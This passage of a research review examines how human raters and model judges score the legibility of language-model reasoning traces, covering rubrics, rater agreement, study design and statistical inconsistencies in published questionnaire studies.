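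Rankings let raters compare more than two texts at once. In the E2E competition, workers ranked five systems' outputs for the same input using RankME, a method Novikova and colleagues introduced in 2018. It builds on magnitude estimation, in which a rater scores each text relative to a reference text, giving a text that is twice as good twice the number. In RankME, raters also score the texts relative to each other. According to *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*, this made ratings significantly more consistent than other ways of collecting them. Ranking five texts also yields ten pairwise comparisons. But the E2E texts were a sentence or two long. Ranking five reasoning traces of 5,000 words would mean reading 25,000 words and remembering the first trace while judging the fifth, so the method is probably practical only for short traces or excerpts.

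Asking for a choice doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers chose between stories by reasoning models and stories by ordinary ones. Two readers agreed on overall preference 51.9% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.04. As a group, the readers still preferred GPT-5's stories to GPT-4o's, with a 95% interval of 52.6% to 69.5%. Both results are possible because if every reader independently picked GPT-5's story 60% of the time, two readers would agree on only 52% of the pairs (0.6² + 0.4²). Taste in stories is presumably more personal than the ability to follow a calculation, but the same arithmetic applies to readability ratings, so a real group preference can be almost useless for predicting what any one reader will find readable.

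Comparisons only rank traces against each other, so a trace can rank above complete gibberish and still be very hard to read. To find out whether people can follow a model's traces at all, researchers need a scale with some fixed meaning.

### The 0–4 legibility rubric

The most detailed scale of this kind is the rubric that Emmons and colleagues published for legibility, together with a separate one for coverage.

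| Score | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Completely understandable and all in the language of the prompt | All the reasoning needed to reach the model's output |
| 3 | Mostly understandable, with an occasional difficult phrase | Most of the necessary steps |
| 2 | Some parts make sense and others don't, or the languages are mixed | Some steps, with several important ones missing |
| 1 | Mostly unintelligible, or only small parts in the language of the prompt | Just a few relevant ideas or steps |
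| 0 | Unintelligible, or in a different language from the prompt | None of the necessary steps |

The rubric's reference reader is the person who asked the model the question, working without outside help. This is sensible, because someone who poses a graduate-level physics problem can be expected to know some physics. The judge's instructions make the standard slightly less clear by also mentioning a "typical, unaided human", who could not follow most graduate-level physics however well the model wrote.

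The language rule follows from the same idea. Emmons and colleagues assume that the user reads the language of the prompt, and they want an unexpected switch to count as a warning sign. They say in their appendix that switching languages earns a score of 0, but their example is a trace written entirely in another language, and a mixture scores 2 under the rubric itself. Either way, the score doesn't distinguish nonsense from a change of language, so a 2 may describe a trace that is half nonsense or one that is half in Chinese.

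Scoring coverage separately from legibility works better. In one example from the judge's instructions, the model answers an English question about a right triangle correctly but in German, and the answer scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. In another, the model describes swimming in a lake under clouds shaped like the numbers in the calculation. This answer scores 2 for both, because the arithmetic is there but a reader can't be sure that the model is doing mathematics.

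Emmons and colleagues score only traces from hard problems that the model solved. They exclude easy problems because the model might not need the trace to solve them and could be writing a justification afterwards. They also leave out wrong answers, because a model tends to write confused traces when a problem is too hard for it, and the legibility score would then partly measure ability. The score therefore doesn't cover failed attempts, which someone looking for a mistake most needs to read.

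The rater was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. To check it, Emmons and colleagues took one good trace for a chemistry problem, which a person had judged, and damaged it by hand, replacing explanations with flowery language, then nonsense, then random characters. The judge's scores matched the ones they expected, but only after they had revised its instructions using these same cases. They then damaged a larger set of real traces automatically, for example by encoding the text, translating it into an invented language or changing language every few words. Legibility scores fell from near 100% of the maximum to between 0 and 50%. These checks show that the judge can distinguish ordinary prose from badly damaged text, but they provide much less evidence that it can distinguish a 3 from a 4, the scores that almost all the real traces received.

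| Model | Average legibility, Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | Average legibility, Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 93.6% |

These percentages are average scores divided by four, so they don't give the share of traces that a person could read. Qwen3's 97.3% means that its traces lost about 0.11 points on average. If every imperfect trace lost a single point, about 11% of all its traces scored below 4. The same calculation gives about 26% when the judge is the smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Emmons and colleagues see no substantial difference between the two judges, and the order of the models is the same with both, but Qwen3's shortfall was more than twice as large with Flash. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took points off, it described the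 traces as repetitive, circular or convoluted. It never gave a real trace less than 2.

### What a human panel would add

The rubric defines legibility by what a human can follow, so a model's score is a prediction about people, which a human panel would test. A language model can read an abbreviated derivation that most people couldn't follow, and length doesn't wear it down as it does a human reader. The rubric deliberately has no penalty for length, so the model could give a 4 to a trace that nearly all human readers would fail to follow.

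A panel would also show how much the choice of reader matters. Three physicists might all give a trace a 4 while people with a general science degree give it anything from 1 to 4, and a single model score would not show that spread. Since the model gives most traces a 4, the panel's sample would need to include plenty of traces that the model scored 2 or 3 and a few damaged ones. The raters should be people who could plausibly have asked the questions.

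### One model from two hosting companies

The near-perfect score for DeepSeek-R1 is hard to reconcile with the findings of Jose (2025), *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. Jose evaluated 14 models and found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their traces before giving a coherent answer. Claude models' traces were more legible. Illegibility rose with the difficulty of the question, and cutting the reasoning off once it passed a threshold of illegibility reduced accuracy by 53%. Jose took this as a sign that the illegible passages were of some use in reaching the answer.

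At least for R1, much of the strangeness seems to have come from the company that ran the model. Anyone can download R1, and several companies host copies. A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist had used R1 a lot, found its traces fluent, and suspected that Jose's examples came from a badly configured copy. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reports a rerun of the experiment with Jose's own code on 100 graduate-level science questions, with three traces per question. The main change was using Novita as the host instead of Targon. GPT-4o graded the traces both times, giving higher scores to less legible text. The average score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. No trace in the rerun scored above 5, whereas Jose had reported scores above 7 for 29.4% of traces.

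Novita's neater traces don't seem to be the result of an altered model. Both hosts appear to have stored the model's parameters at the same reduced precision, and R1 answered more questions correctly on Novita (40.5% against 36.6%). On the questions where Targon's traces had been worst, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. If one of the copies was faulty, it was probably Targon's.

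The human reading was informal. nostalgebraist looked over the new traces and wrote that, "at a glance", none was illegible in any meaningful sense. GPT-4o had criticized the three traces that scored 5 for chemical notation, repetition and awkward phrasing, but those faults fall far short of gibberish. Jose replied that the rerun was pretty convincing and that the paper didn't support some of its claims with good evidence. Jose also passed on feedback from others that the grader had given inflated scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. That would be a measurement fault separate from the hosting problem, and Jose thought it was the smaller of the two. No panel of raters scored either set of traces, so the gap between 4.30 and 2.30 reflects only GPT-4o's grades, though the samples of Targon's output leave little doubt that something was badly wrong with it.

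The rerun covers only R1. Jose suspected that the results for QwQ depended less on the host but wasn't confident. Jose also argued that illegible text may help a model more than no reasoning, even if clear text would help it most. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a post by another author on the forum LessWrong, also describes difficulties in getting open models to produce illegible reasoning, and limits to using a language model to detect it.

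The choice of which traces to keep may explain some of the remaining difference from Emmons and colleagues' results. In the rerun, 60 of Targon's traces scored 7 or more for illegibility, and 42 of those led to wrong answers. A study that kept only correct answers would have discarded at least 70% of these traces before scoring.

Researchers running a study with human raters should treat the text they show as part of the experiment. They should save the exact traces and report the host, the sampling settings and the rule for including or excluding answers. They should also check that the model performs as well as expected on the task. Jose wrote afterwards that comparing hosts on capability tests would have been the right approach. Researchers should also read a few dozen traces themselves before paying people to rate them.

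### One kind of trace per rater, or all of them

Researchers comparing raw traces with summaries can give each rater only one kind (a between-subjects design) or have every rater judge both (a within-subjects design).

With one kind per rater, strictness is a serious nuisance, because one group may happen to contain more harsh raters than the other. With n raters for each kind and one score from each rater for each kind they see, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

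$$\text{SE}_{\text{one kind}} = \sqrt{\frac{2(\sigma^2_R + \sigma^2_E)}{n}} \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{both kinds}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2_E}{n}}$$

where $\sigma^2_R$ is the variance in strictness and $\sigma^2_E$ is the remaining noise. When the same people rate both kinds, their strictness cancels out. If $\sigma^2_R$ is 0.64 and $\sigma^2_E$ is 0.36, twenty people who rate both kinds give a standard error of 0.19. Separate groups would need 56 people each, or 112 in total, to do as well. (This leaves out differences between individual traces, which call for more traces in either design.)

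Showing the same rater both a raw trace and a summary can bias the scores. A raw trace that seemed acceptable alone may seem much worse right after a tidy summary, so the scores partly measure the contrast. Raters can also guess what the researchers hope to find. If both texts deal with the same problem, the rater already knows the solution when reading the second, which makes it easier to follow.

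*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether interactive diagrams help people understand R1's reasoning traces. Each of the 18 participants saw one trace as raw text, one as a timeline and one as a set of nested boxes. Each trace was for a different problem, so nobody read the same one twice. The diagrams included summaries written by another model. A balanced Latin square spread the formats and problems evenly over the first, second and third positions, so that practice and fatigue wouldn't favor any one of them.

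Participants rated how easy the task had been on a seven-point scale, and the median was 6 for the timeline, 5 for the boxes and 4 for the raw text. Only the difference between the timeline and the raw text was statistically significant. When participants chose a favorite at the end, 11 picked the boxes, 6 the timeline and 1 the raw text. Ease and preference are separate questions, and here the timeline got the better ease ratings while the boxes got more votes. The contrast between formats may well have widened the gap between the diagrams and the raw text, since participants could see that the researchers had put their effort into the diagrams. The study also used only three traces, so it can't show that the result would hold for other problems, and more participants wouldn't fix this.

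The better design depends on the claim. To test whether summaries are easier to follow than raw traces, it makes sense to show every rater both and balance the order. To test whether users find one model's traces readable, a study should show raters only that model's traces, because most users will have nothing to compare them with. A study with enough money could test both claims by separately analyzing the score each rater gave their first trace, when they had nothing to compare it with, and then using all the scores to compare summaries with raw traces.

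## Questionnaire studies of reasoning traces

Very few researchers have asked ordinary readers to score raw traces. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had 100 people score traces to find out whether those that work best for training small models are also ones people can follow. Each participant saw only one kind of trace, so none could compare a raw trace with a tidier one.

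The researchers recruited 25 US residents for each of four kinds of trace through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. The group was well educated, with about half holding an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification and roughly a third or more holding a master's degree or a doctorate. The session was meant to take about 15 minutes.

### What participants read

All participants saw the same five problems. Each contained a question, a model's answer, the reasoning, and a list of dated facts about a person. One problem listed Stine Bosse's employers and asked where else she worked while she was at the company TDC, from September 2004 to February 2006. Tryg and Alka both employed her from 2002 to 2011, so both are correct answers to the question.

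The 2026 conference version of the study, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, prints the texts. For the Bosse problem they look like this:

| Kind of trace | Where it came from | Approximate length | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw R1 trace | DeepSeek-R1 | 270 words | Checks every employer's dates, then hesitates over whether a question about one "employer" can have two answers |
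| Summary | GPT-4o-mini, condensing the R1 trace | 55 words | Gives the TDC dates and the two employers that overlap |
| After-the-fact explanation | GPT-4o-mini, given the problem, trace and answer | 180 words | Checks the dates again, with remarks about what the user probably wants |
| Correct trace | A program that fills in a template | 50 words | Names the type of time relation ("during") and copies out the two relevant facts |

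An appendix heading describes all of these as the output of models after training, but the main text gives the origins listed in the table. The two descriptions therefore differ on whose writing the participants judged.

### The questions and the scores

After each example, participants rated six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). At the end, they answered three questions about workload on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), where lower is better.

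| Dimension | Wording (slightly shortened) | Correct trace | Summary | Explanation | Raw R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | I could anticipate the next steps or conclusions from earlier parts | 4.82 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 3.48 |
| Comprehensibility | I understood the model's reasoning | 4.56 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 3.46 |
| Comprehensibility | I could follow each step without confusion | 4.84 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 3.46 |
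| Interpretability | The reasoning helped me understand why the model acted or concluded as it did | 4.86 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 3.31 |
| Faithfulness | There were no major gaps or missing steps | 4.72 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 3.33 |
| Faithfulness | The reasoning is consistent with the facts or evidence provided | 4.84 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 3.34 |
| Mental demand | How mentally demanding was the task? | 2.31 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 4.65 |
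| Effort | How hard did you have to work to reach your level of performance? | 2.86 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 4.54 |
| Frustration | How frustrated, stressed and annoyed were you? | 2.42 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 4.58 |

The third statement, about following each step, is closest to readability. Raw traces scored 3.46 on it and correct traces 4.84.

Readers may not have rated the six statements separately, though. The explanations scored between 4.26 and 4.29 on all of them, which would be unlikely if readers had judged predictability, gaps and agreement with the facts independently. A general impression of the text (the halo effect described earlier) would produce similarly close scores.

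The workload questions come from the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Hart and Staveland developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. The full six-part questionnaire also asks about physical demand, time pressure and how well people think they did (see the version in *TreeReader*, a 2025 study of software for reading academic papers). In the original procedure, each person weighted the six parts by how much each contributed to the workload. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), researchers now commonly skip the weights because collecting them takes time and the benefit is unclear. But the unweighted average can differ a lot from the weighted one, according to *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025).

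Bhambri and colleagues used only three of the six parts of the NASA-TLX, so their average of 4.59 for raw traces isn't comparable with a full NASA-TLX score from another study. Leaving out physical demand didn't matter, but the question about time pressure would have been useful for the longest texts, and people's ratings of their own success could have shown whether the raw-trace group felt they had failed at something.

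The workload scores separate raw traces from the other three types but don't clearly rank those three. Summaries averaged 2.43 over the three questions, explanations 2.50 and correct traces 2.53. Bhambri and colleagues describe the correct traces as the easiest to follow, which fits the statements and the mental demand score, but participants reported more effort with correct traces than with summaries or explanations.

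It's also a little odd that people who leaned towards agreeing that they could follow each step reported nearly the highest possible workload. The five raw traces total roughly 1,400 words, about the length of a magazine article. Because the questionnaire asked about workload only once, for the whole task, it's unclear whether one confusing trace or all five caused the high workload. A larger experiment, covered in the section on ratings and performance, found no difference in workload.

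### What the ratings support

These readers liked raw R1 traces less than the three alternatives. The reason is much less clear, because the traces differ in several ways.

Length alone could explain the order. In the Bosse example, the average score over the six statements falls as the traces get longer, from 4.77 for the correct trace (about 50 words) to 4.48 for the summary (55), 4.28 for the explanation (180) and 3.40 for the raw trace (270). A reader might object to R1's reasoning, or might just not want to read about Paramount Pictures and Vassar College before getting to the answer. To separate these two explanations, researchers would need long traces in clean prose and short ones in R1's style.

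The texts also differ in content and in source, with R1, GPT-4o-mini and a template each producing some of them. Participants could see the facts and the answer on the screen, which made a correct trace easy to approve because it did little more than point to the right lines. It contained no comparison of dates or explanation of why the other employers were wrong, but participants still gave it 4.72 for having no major gaps. They could probably fill in the missing comparison themselves, which would be much harder with a page of algebra.

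In at least one example, the raw trace was more accurate than the explanation. A question about the Canadian politician Pierre-Joseph-Olivier Chauveau has two correct answers, Premier of Quebec and Speaker of the Senate, and the raw trace finds both. The explanation rejects the second because nobody can sit in both houses of parliament at once, even though the listed facts include both posts. The explanations still averaged 4.29 for consistency with the facts. Without separate scores for each problem, it's impossible to tell whether readers noticed this error and marked the explanation down.

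One of the two "faithfulness" statements is about missing steps, which resembles what Emmons and colleagues call coverage, and the other is about agreement with the given facts. Neither tests what produced the model's answer. The correct traces scored highest on both, although according to the main text, a program wrote them from the known answers and no model reasoned that way.

All six of R1's scores were above 3, the midpoint, so the average reader was between neutral and mild agreement. It is fair to call R1's traces the "least interpretable" of the four kinds, but it would be wrong to conclude that people couldn't follow them.

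Bhambri and colleagues also do not report inter-rater agreement in either version, although 25 people rated each text and Krippendorff's alpha would have been easy to calculate. The study used five problems of one type, which is a narrow basis for a claim about reasoning traces in general. The researchers acknowledge that they chose simple questions that lay readers could handle, and they suggest using experts for mathematics and coding.

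### The link with training

In a second experiment in the 2025 paper, Bhambri and colleagues trained four small models, two Llama and two Qwen, on each kind of trace paired with correct answers. Raw R1 traces gave the best accuracy for all but Qwen3-8B. Correct traces gave the worst results of the four kinds that people had rated. The researchers concluded that developers should choose training traces for performance and produce explanations for users separately.

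That advice is sensible, but the experiment doesn't show that readability makes a model less accurate. In the conference version, Bhambri and colleagues also trained models on deliberately wrong traces, which put the wrong facts into the same template. With Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy on the same kind of question was 52.9% after training on correct traces, 60.3% after training on answers alone and 63.9% after training on wrong traces. The order was the same for the smaller Llama model. A wrong trace in the same template should be about as easy to read as a correct one, so readability can't explain the 11-point difference in accuracy between them.

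### Statistics that don't fit together

The exact numbers are less reliable than the direction of the result. Both versions label every score in the table a median, but the median of whole-number ratings must be a whole number or end in .5. A score of 4.55 therefore cannot be an ordinary median, and the figures are presumably averages.

Even if the workload scores are averages, they don't match the reported group size of 25. Each person answered the workload questions once, so an average over 25 people must be a multiple of 0.04, and ten of the twelve scores aren't. The R1 scores would fit a group of 26, the summary scores 23 and the explanation scores 24, so some groups may have been slightly larger or smaller than reported. No group size from 20 to 30 reproduces all three scores for the correct traces.

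The reported number of participants also varies. The 2025 paper's introduction gives 125 people in five groups of 25, while its abstract and methods give 100 in four groups. The conference version uses 100 throughout. It prints a deliberately wrong trace next to each of the other four, so a fifth group may have rated the wrong traces, but neither version reports such ratings.

To compare groups, the researchers used the Mann–Whitney U test. It takes every possible pair of one person from each group, here 25 × 25 = 625 pairs, and counts how often the person from the first group gave the higher score, with ties counting as half. If the groups don't differ, U should be near half of 625, or 312.5. For reasonably large groups without ties, the test converts the distance from that midpoint into a standard score:

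$$z = \frac{U - n_1 n_2/2}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2 (n_1 + n_2 + 1)/12}}$$

For predictability, Bhambri and colleagues report U = 176.5 between raw and correct traces. That gives z = (176.5 − 312.5) / 51.5, or about −2.64. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups were really alike, is then about .008. The paper gives .00022. The other comparisons of raw with correct traces have similar problems:

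| Dimension | Reported U | Reported p | p from U, without ties | Pairs favoring the correct trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | 176.5 | .00022 | .008 | 72% |
| Comprehensibility | 175 | .00019 | .008 | 72% |
| Interpretability | 161 | .00014 | .003 | 74% |
| Faithfulness | 178.5 | .00015 | .009 | 71% |
| Mental demand | 194 | .00036 | .02 | 69% |
| Effort | 176 | .00013 | .008 | 72% |
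| Frustration | 102.5 | .01287 | .00005 | 84% |

Ties lower the p-value, but about 39 of the 50 people would need to have the same score to bring the first row down to .00022. That is very hard to reconcile with averages of 3.48 and 4.82. The frustration row is wrong in the other direction, and the main text gives its U as 176.5 instead of 102.5. The U of 102.2 in a different comparison can't be right because U moves in steps of one half.

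The recalculated values matter because the researchers applied a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter significance threshold when a study runs many tests. With seven tests, the threshold drops from the usual .05 to about .007. Most of the recalculated values in the table are slightly above .007, and allowing for ties would probably bring several back below it.

The last column gives the effect size, calculated from U. For predictability, it is 1 − 176.5/625, or about 0.72. This means that if one person were picked at random from each group, the reader of correct traces would give the better score about 72% of the time, counting ties as half. On the rank-biserial scale, which runs from −1 to 1 with 0 for no difference, the effect is 0.44. The difference is substantial, but in many pairs the reader of raw traces gave an equal or better score.

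The mental demand results have a more basic problem, because the reported U values are too high to be consistent with the published averages. On a scale from 1 to 5, raw traces averaged 4.65 and correct traces 2.31. With those averages, U could be at most about 138, but the reported value is 194. That maximum assumes the greatest possible overlap between the two groups, with about a third of the correct-trace readers answering 5 and the rest 1, and about a third of the raw-trace readers answering 4 and the rest 5. The reported values are also too high for the comparisons of raw traces with summaries (237.5, against a maximum of about 197) and with explanations (264, against a maximum of about 203).

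According to the 2025 paper, neither of those last two comparisons was significant. The conference version omits the table of U values and reports that raw traces imposed a higher workload than the other kinds in all comparisons. The average scores support that claim but the earlier tests don't, and only the individual answers could show which is right.

The summary on the Bhambri and colleagues project page also slightly overstates the gap. It compares the raw traces' average over six statements (3.39) with the correct traces' score on one statement (4.86). Averaged over the same six statements, the scores are about 3.40 and 4.77. It is still unlikely that readers preferred the raw traces, since the correct traces scored more than a point higher on every statement, but these problems mean that the p-values shouldn't count as evidence.

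### The same dimensions with eight evaluators

*R2IF* (Cheng, Wang et al., 2026) reused the four dimensions to evaluate a new training method for function calling, which means turning a request such as "What's the weather in San Francisco?" into a command that other software can run. The method rewards a model for a correct command and for reasoning that explains how it chose each value, for example that the weather tool takes the location as city and state. The reward also depends on whether a separate "student" model does better when given the reasoning.

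Eight evaluators each assessed five tasks. They scored reasoning from the original Llama 3.2 3B model and from three trained versions of it. One version was trained with a reward only for correct, properly formatted commands ("binary"), another with an existing method called ToolRL, and the third with R2IF.

| | Original | Binary | ToolRL | R2IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | 2.825 | 2.450 | 2.875 | 4.850 |
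| Comprehensibility | 3.150 | 2.725 | 3.300 | 4.825 |
| Interpretability | 2.875 | 2.575 | 2.900 | 4.800 |
| Faithfulness | 2.775 | 2.275 | 2.650 | 4.775 |
| Average trace length on the main benchmark, in tokens | 119 | 99 | 92 | 163 |
| Accuracy on the main benchmark | 37.6% | 64.3% | 66.3% | 72.2% |

Every score is a multiple of 1/40, as an average of 8 × 5 ratings should be, so the scores at least fit the design. The gap of around two points is very large for a five-point scale. Cheng and colleagues report that R2IF's advantage over each alternative was statistically significant (p < .05), but they don't name the test.

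The paper also doesn't report whether the evaluators were blind to the method behind each trace. This omission is serious because one method scores close to the maximum on everything. If the evaluators were colleagues who knew which traces came from the new system, enthusiasm could account for part of the gap. The paper doesn't describe the evaluators' background or give the wording of the questions.

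As evidence of reliability, Cheng and colleagues cite a Cronbach's alpha above 0.7 on every dimension. This shows that scores rose and fell together, but not that evaluators gave the same scores. Two of the original dimensions had only one statement each, so they probably calculated alpha across evaluators or tasks rather than statements. If they calculated it across the eight evaluators, an alpha of exactly 0.7 implies a reliability of only about 0.23 for a single evaluator, by the Spearman-Brown formula. The true figure could be much higher, because they give only a lower limit for alpha.

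Still, people don't always prefer shorter traces. R2IF's traces were the longest of the four, at 163 tokens, and got the best scores. But all four kinds were short, and even R2IF's were well under half the length of the R1 traces in the Prolific study. In traces this short, readers may welcome an extra sentence explaining a choice without wanting another 200 words of checking.

Correct commands could also have raised the ratings, since R2IF had the highest accuracy and the paper doesn't mention matching the traces on correctness. But accuracy alone can't explain the ratings, because the binary version was far more accurate than the original model and still scored lower on all four dimensions. Its lower scores would be expected if outcome-based reinforcement learning doesn't directly reward readable writing. They could also be noise, since there were only eight evaluators and the differences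 were 0.3 to 0.5.

Human readers gave R2IF's reasoning a score of 4.8, but a high human rating evidently doesn't guarantee that another model can use the text. The student model's success rate was 5 percentage points higher with R2IF's reasoning than without it on the main benchmark, but 28 points lower on a second benchmark, ACEBench. Reasoning from the other versions lowered the ACEBench success rate even more.

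### Readability as one score among several

Other researchers have asked about readability explicitly, usually as a small part of a paper on a new training method. *Distilling Counterfactual Reasoning from Language to Vision* (2025) rated the readability of reasoning about videos from 0 (unreadable) to 5 (excellent). Two annotators with professional backgrounds in computer vision and causal inference each scored 100 randomly chosen traces of every type, and the researchers averaged their scores. A hundred traces per type is far better coverage than five problems, but averaging hides any disagreement between the annotators.

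The annotators were told to ignore whether the final answer was correct. But the rubric marks down redundant steps, so an "understandable" trace with repetition gets a 3 out of 5. Emmons and colleagues deliberately left length out of their rubric. An R1-style trace in which the model checks its answer three times could therefore correctly get a 4 out of 4 on the Emmons rubric and a 3 out of 5 on this one.

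In *CLARity* (2025), people who had passed professional examinations in law or medicine rated 50 responses for correctness, professionalism and readability, each from 1 to 5. Models trained with an extra reward for consistent reasoning got higher average readability scores than models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The raters scored the clarity and fluency of the generated text, so the scores don't separate the trace's readability from the final answer's. They also judged correctness in the same session, so a halo effect is possible here too.

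Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026), in *Think²*, did more to prevent bias. They prompted a Qwen model to reason in three phases (planning, monitoring and evaluation) and compared its traces with those from simpler prompts. Volunteers from their institute saw pairs of traces in random order, with the model and prompt hidden, and each person judged 10 of the 580 pairs. The volunteers preferred the three-phase traces for trustworthiness in 84.1% of pairs, for self-awareness in 84.2% and for real-world use in 80.0%.

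These percentages exclude ties, and Elenjical and colleagues report neither the number of ties nor an agreement figure. Hiding a prompt's name doesn't fully blind raters if the trace itself contains the label "monitoring phase". A trace with that label will look self-aware to most people, whether or not the monitoring catches anything.

None of the three comparisons asked which trace was easier to read, although the one about real-world use told annotators to consider clarity. The much narrower preference for ReFIne's labeled traces is a reason not to treat trust as a substitute for readability, though the two studies aren't directly comparable because their models, prompts and raters differed. The annotators' preference about which trace to trust was also much stronger than any difference in correctness. They found errors in 4.1% of the three-phase traces and 7.4% of the others, so both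 traces in most pairs were probably free of errors.

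## How far raters agree, and whether expertise matters

The questionnaire studies of reasoning traces report very little about how far their raters agreed, so most of the evidence comes from related studies in which people rated short explanations or finished answers, sorted reasoning into types, or looked for errors. Agreement figures in this evidence range from slightly below zero to above 0.9. Raters' credentials explain little of that range, much less than the question they had to answer does.

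### Overall impressions

Hsu and colleagues ran an early test in 2024. They had language models decide whether social media posts were hateful and explain each decision in three sentences for a college, high-school, middle-school or sixth-grade reader. Five annotators with backgrounds in computational linguistics or machine learning then read the same 200 explanations. They guessed the intended reading level and rated coherence and informativeness on four-point scales. Even after the researchers merged the four points of each scale into two, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.037 and Fleiss's kappa was 0.139. (The two coefficients should be almost identical for complete two-category ratings, so they presumably come from different calculations, but both are very low.)

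The annotators identified the intended level 23.7% of the time, when guessing among four options would give 25%. The texts barely differed, so this result doesn't show that the annotators judged poorly. The researchers defined the levels by Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based on the length of sentences and words, with target scores of 30, 50, 70 and 90. Across the whole dataset, the explanations from one of the two models averaged 48, 51, 57 and 62, and those from the other averaged 49, 52, 57 and 57, so the averages spanned only 14 and 8 points instead of the requested 60. The topic may also have lowered agreement, since people feel differently about hate speech, and the annotators who labeled the original posts reached an alpha of only 0.46.

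Agreement was higher in *Punching Above Its Weight* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2025), which put 20 questions about pancreatic cancer to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1. Two physicians who knew generative AI well scored both models' reasoning for logical coherence and error handling, with a kappa of 0.624. They did not see the questions, so they could judge whether the reasoning was coherent but not whether it addressed the problem. The 40 texts were also of two visibly different kinds, because OpenAI showed users a filtered version of o1's reasoning instead of the raw trace. Agreeing that one kind is better is easier than agreeing on scores for texts of the same kind.

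Raters can agree closely on a broad impression if the scale has clear anchors. In *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026), two senior clinicians scored the overall quality of 40 AI agent runs on a seven-point scale with anchors fixed in advance, and their weighted kappa was 0.82. They were judging a record of what each agent looked up and did, which is more concrete than prose.

### Types of reasoning

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) had two annotators classify the style of reasoning in traces from two related Qwen models, a reasoning model and an ordinary model told to think step by step. The problems asked whether one statement follows from another, often in cases where formal logic and everyday sense conflict. For example, textbook logic accepts that "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle" implies "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle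 or incinerate it at home", but most people would reject this.

The annotators read 34 traces from each model and independently labeled each one as formal, everyday, undetermined or mixed. Kappa was 0.29 for the reasoning model and 0.15 for the ordinary one, and most of the disagreements were between "formal" and "mixed". People can disagree about how to label a readable text, as the annotators did with the ordinary model's trace for the recycling problem. Its main reasoning is that burning plastic is harmful and that the first statement does not permit it, but it also includes the logical rule that P implies "P or Q". One annotator called this everyday reasoning and the other called it mixed. Both probably understood the trace and disagreed only about how much logic a trace needs to count as mixed.

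The annotators had also marked whether each trace explicitly used logical language, appealed to everyday interpretation, or expressed uncertainty. Ozeki and colleagues used these marks to assign new labels. A trace with only logical cues became "formal", one with only everyday cues became "everyday", one with both became "conflict", and anything else became "undetermined". Kappa rose to 0.48 for the reasoning model and 0.19 for the ordinary one.

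Nobody reread or relabeled a trace, so the gain can't reflect clearer text. The task had become easier because annotators only had to spot the signals, and a fixed rule set how to weigh mixed ones. The categories also changed meaning. "Undetermined" had been used for traces that expressed uncertainty, but it now included any trace without logical or everyday cues. The kappas before and after the revision therefore measure agreement on different things.

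Ozeki and colleagues conclude that the reasoning model's traces contain more explicit signals, while the ordinary model's are more ambiguous. That is plausible, since a trace full of truth tables is easy to recognize as logic, but 34 traces is a very small sample. If raters would agree on a third of them by chance, a kappa of 0.29 has a margin of error of about 0.25 either way, and that range includes all four values. A trace that is easy to classify as formal logic may still be very hard for most people to read.

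Agreement can be much higher when people classify single steps. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, divided 31 traces on mathematics, physics and chemistry into steps and gave each step one of eight labels, such as planning, reasoning or restatement. They also recorded how steps were connected, for instance when one verified or contradicted another. Four of the researchers annotated the traces, two per trace. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.885 for the labels on 1,657 steps and 0.919 for connections among 122,630 pairs of steps. Almost all of those pairs were unconnected, so raw agreement would have been close to 100% anyway, but an alpha this high means the annotators mostly found the same rare connections.

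The conditions strongly favored agreement. The annotators belonged to the team that devised the scheme, and one of them had already split every trace into steps, so they could not disagree about where a step began. They still labeled some sentences differently. For example, one annotator labeled a sentence stating that the midpoint formula would give a point's coordinates as reasoning, and the other labeled it as planning. People from outside the team would probably agree less.

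Measured agreement can depend as much on the rule for counting a match as on the annotators. In *MR-Align* (2025), two people labeled 775 reasoning steps by type. Their agreement was 0.51 when labels had to match exactly and 0.83 under a looser standard called "entailment-style agreement". The paper attributes the difference to annotators emphasizing different facets of the same passage.

Some well-known descriptions of traces have weaker evidence behind them than this. Marjanović and colleagues divided R1's reasoning into stages, such as defining the problem and reconsidering an earlier answer. GPT-4o labeled 400 traces with these stages, and the researchers inspected the results. Inspection can catch obvious mistakes, but people shown an existing label may accept one they would not have chosen themselves. Lee and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier schemes, several of which were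 not checked for agreement between people.

Judging a step's importance is probably even harder, because the reader has to imagine what the model would have done without it. Lim and colleagues, whose study a later section covers, report alphas from 0.05 to 0.48.

### Finding errors

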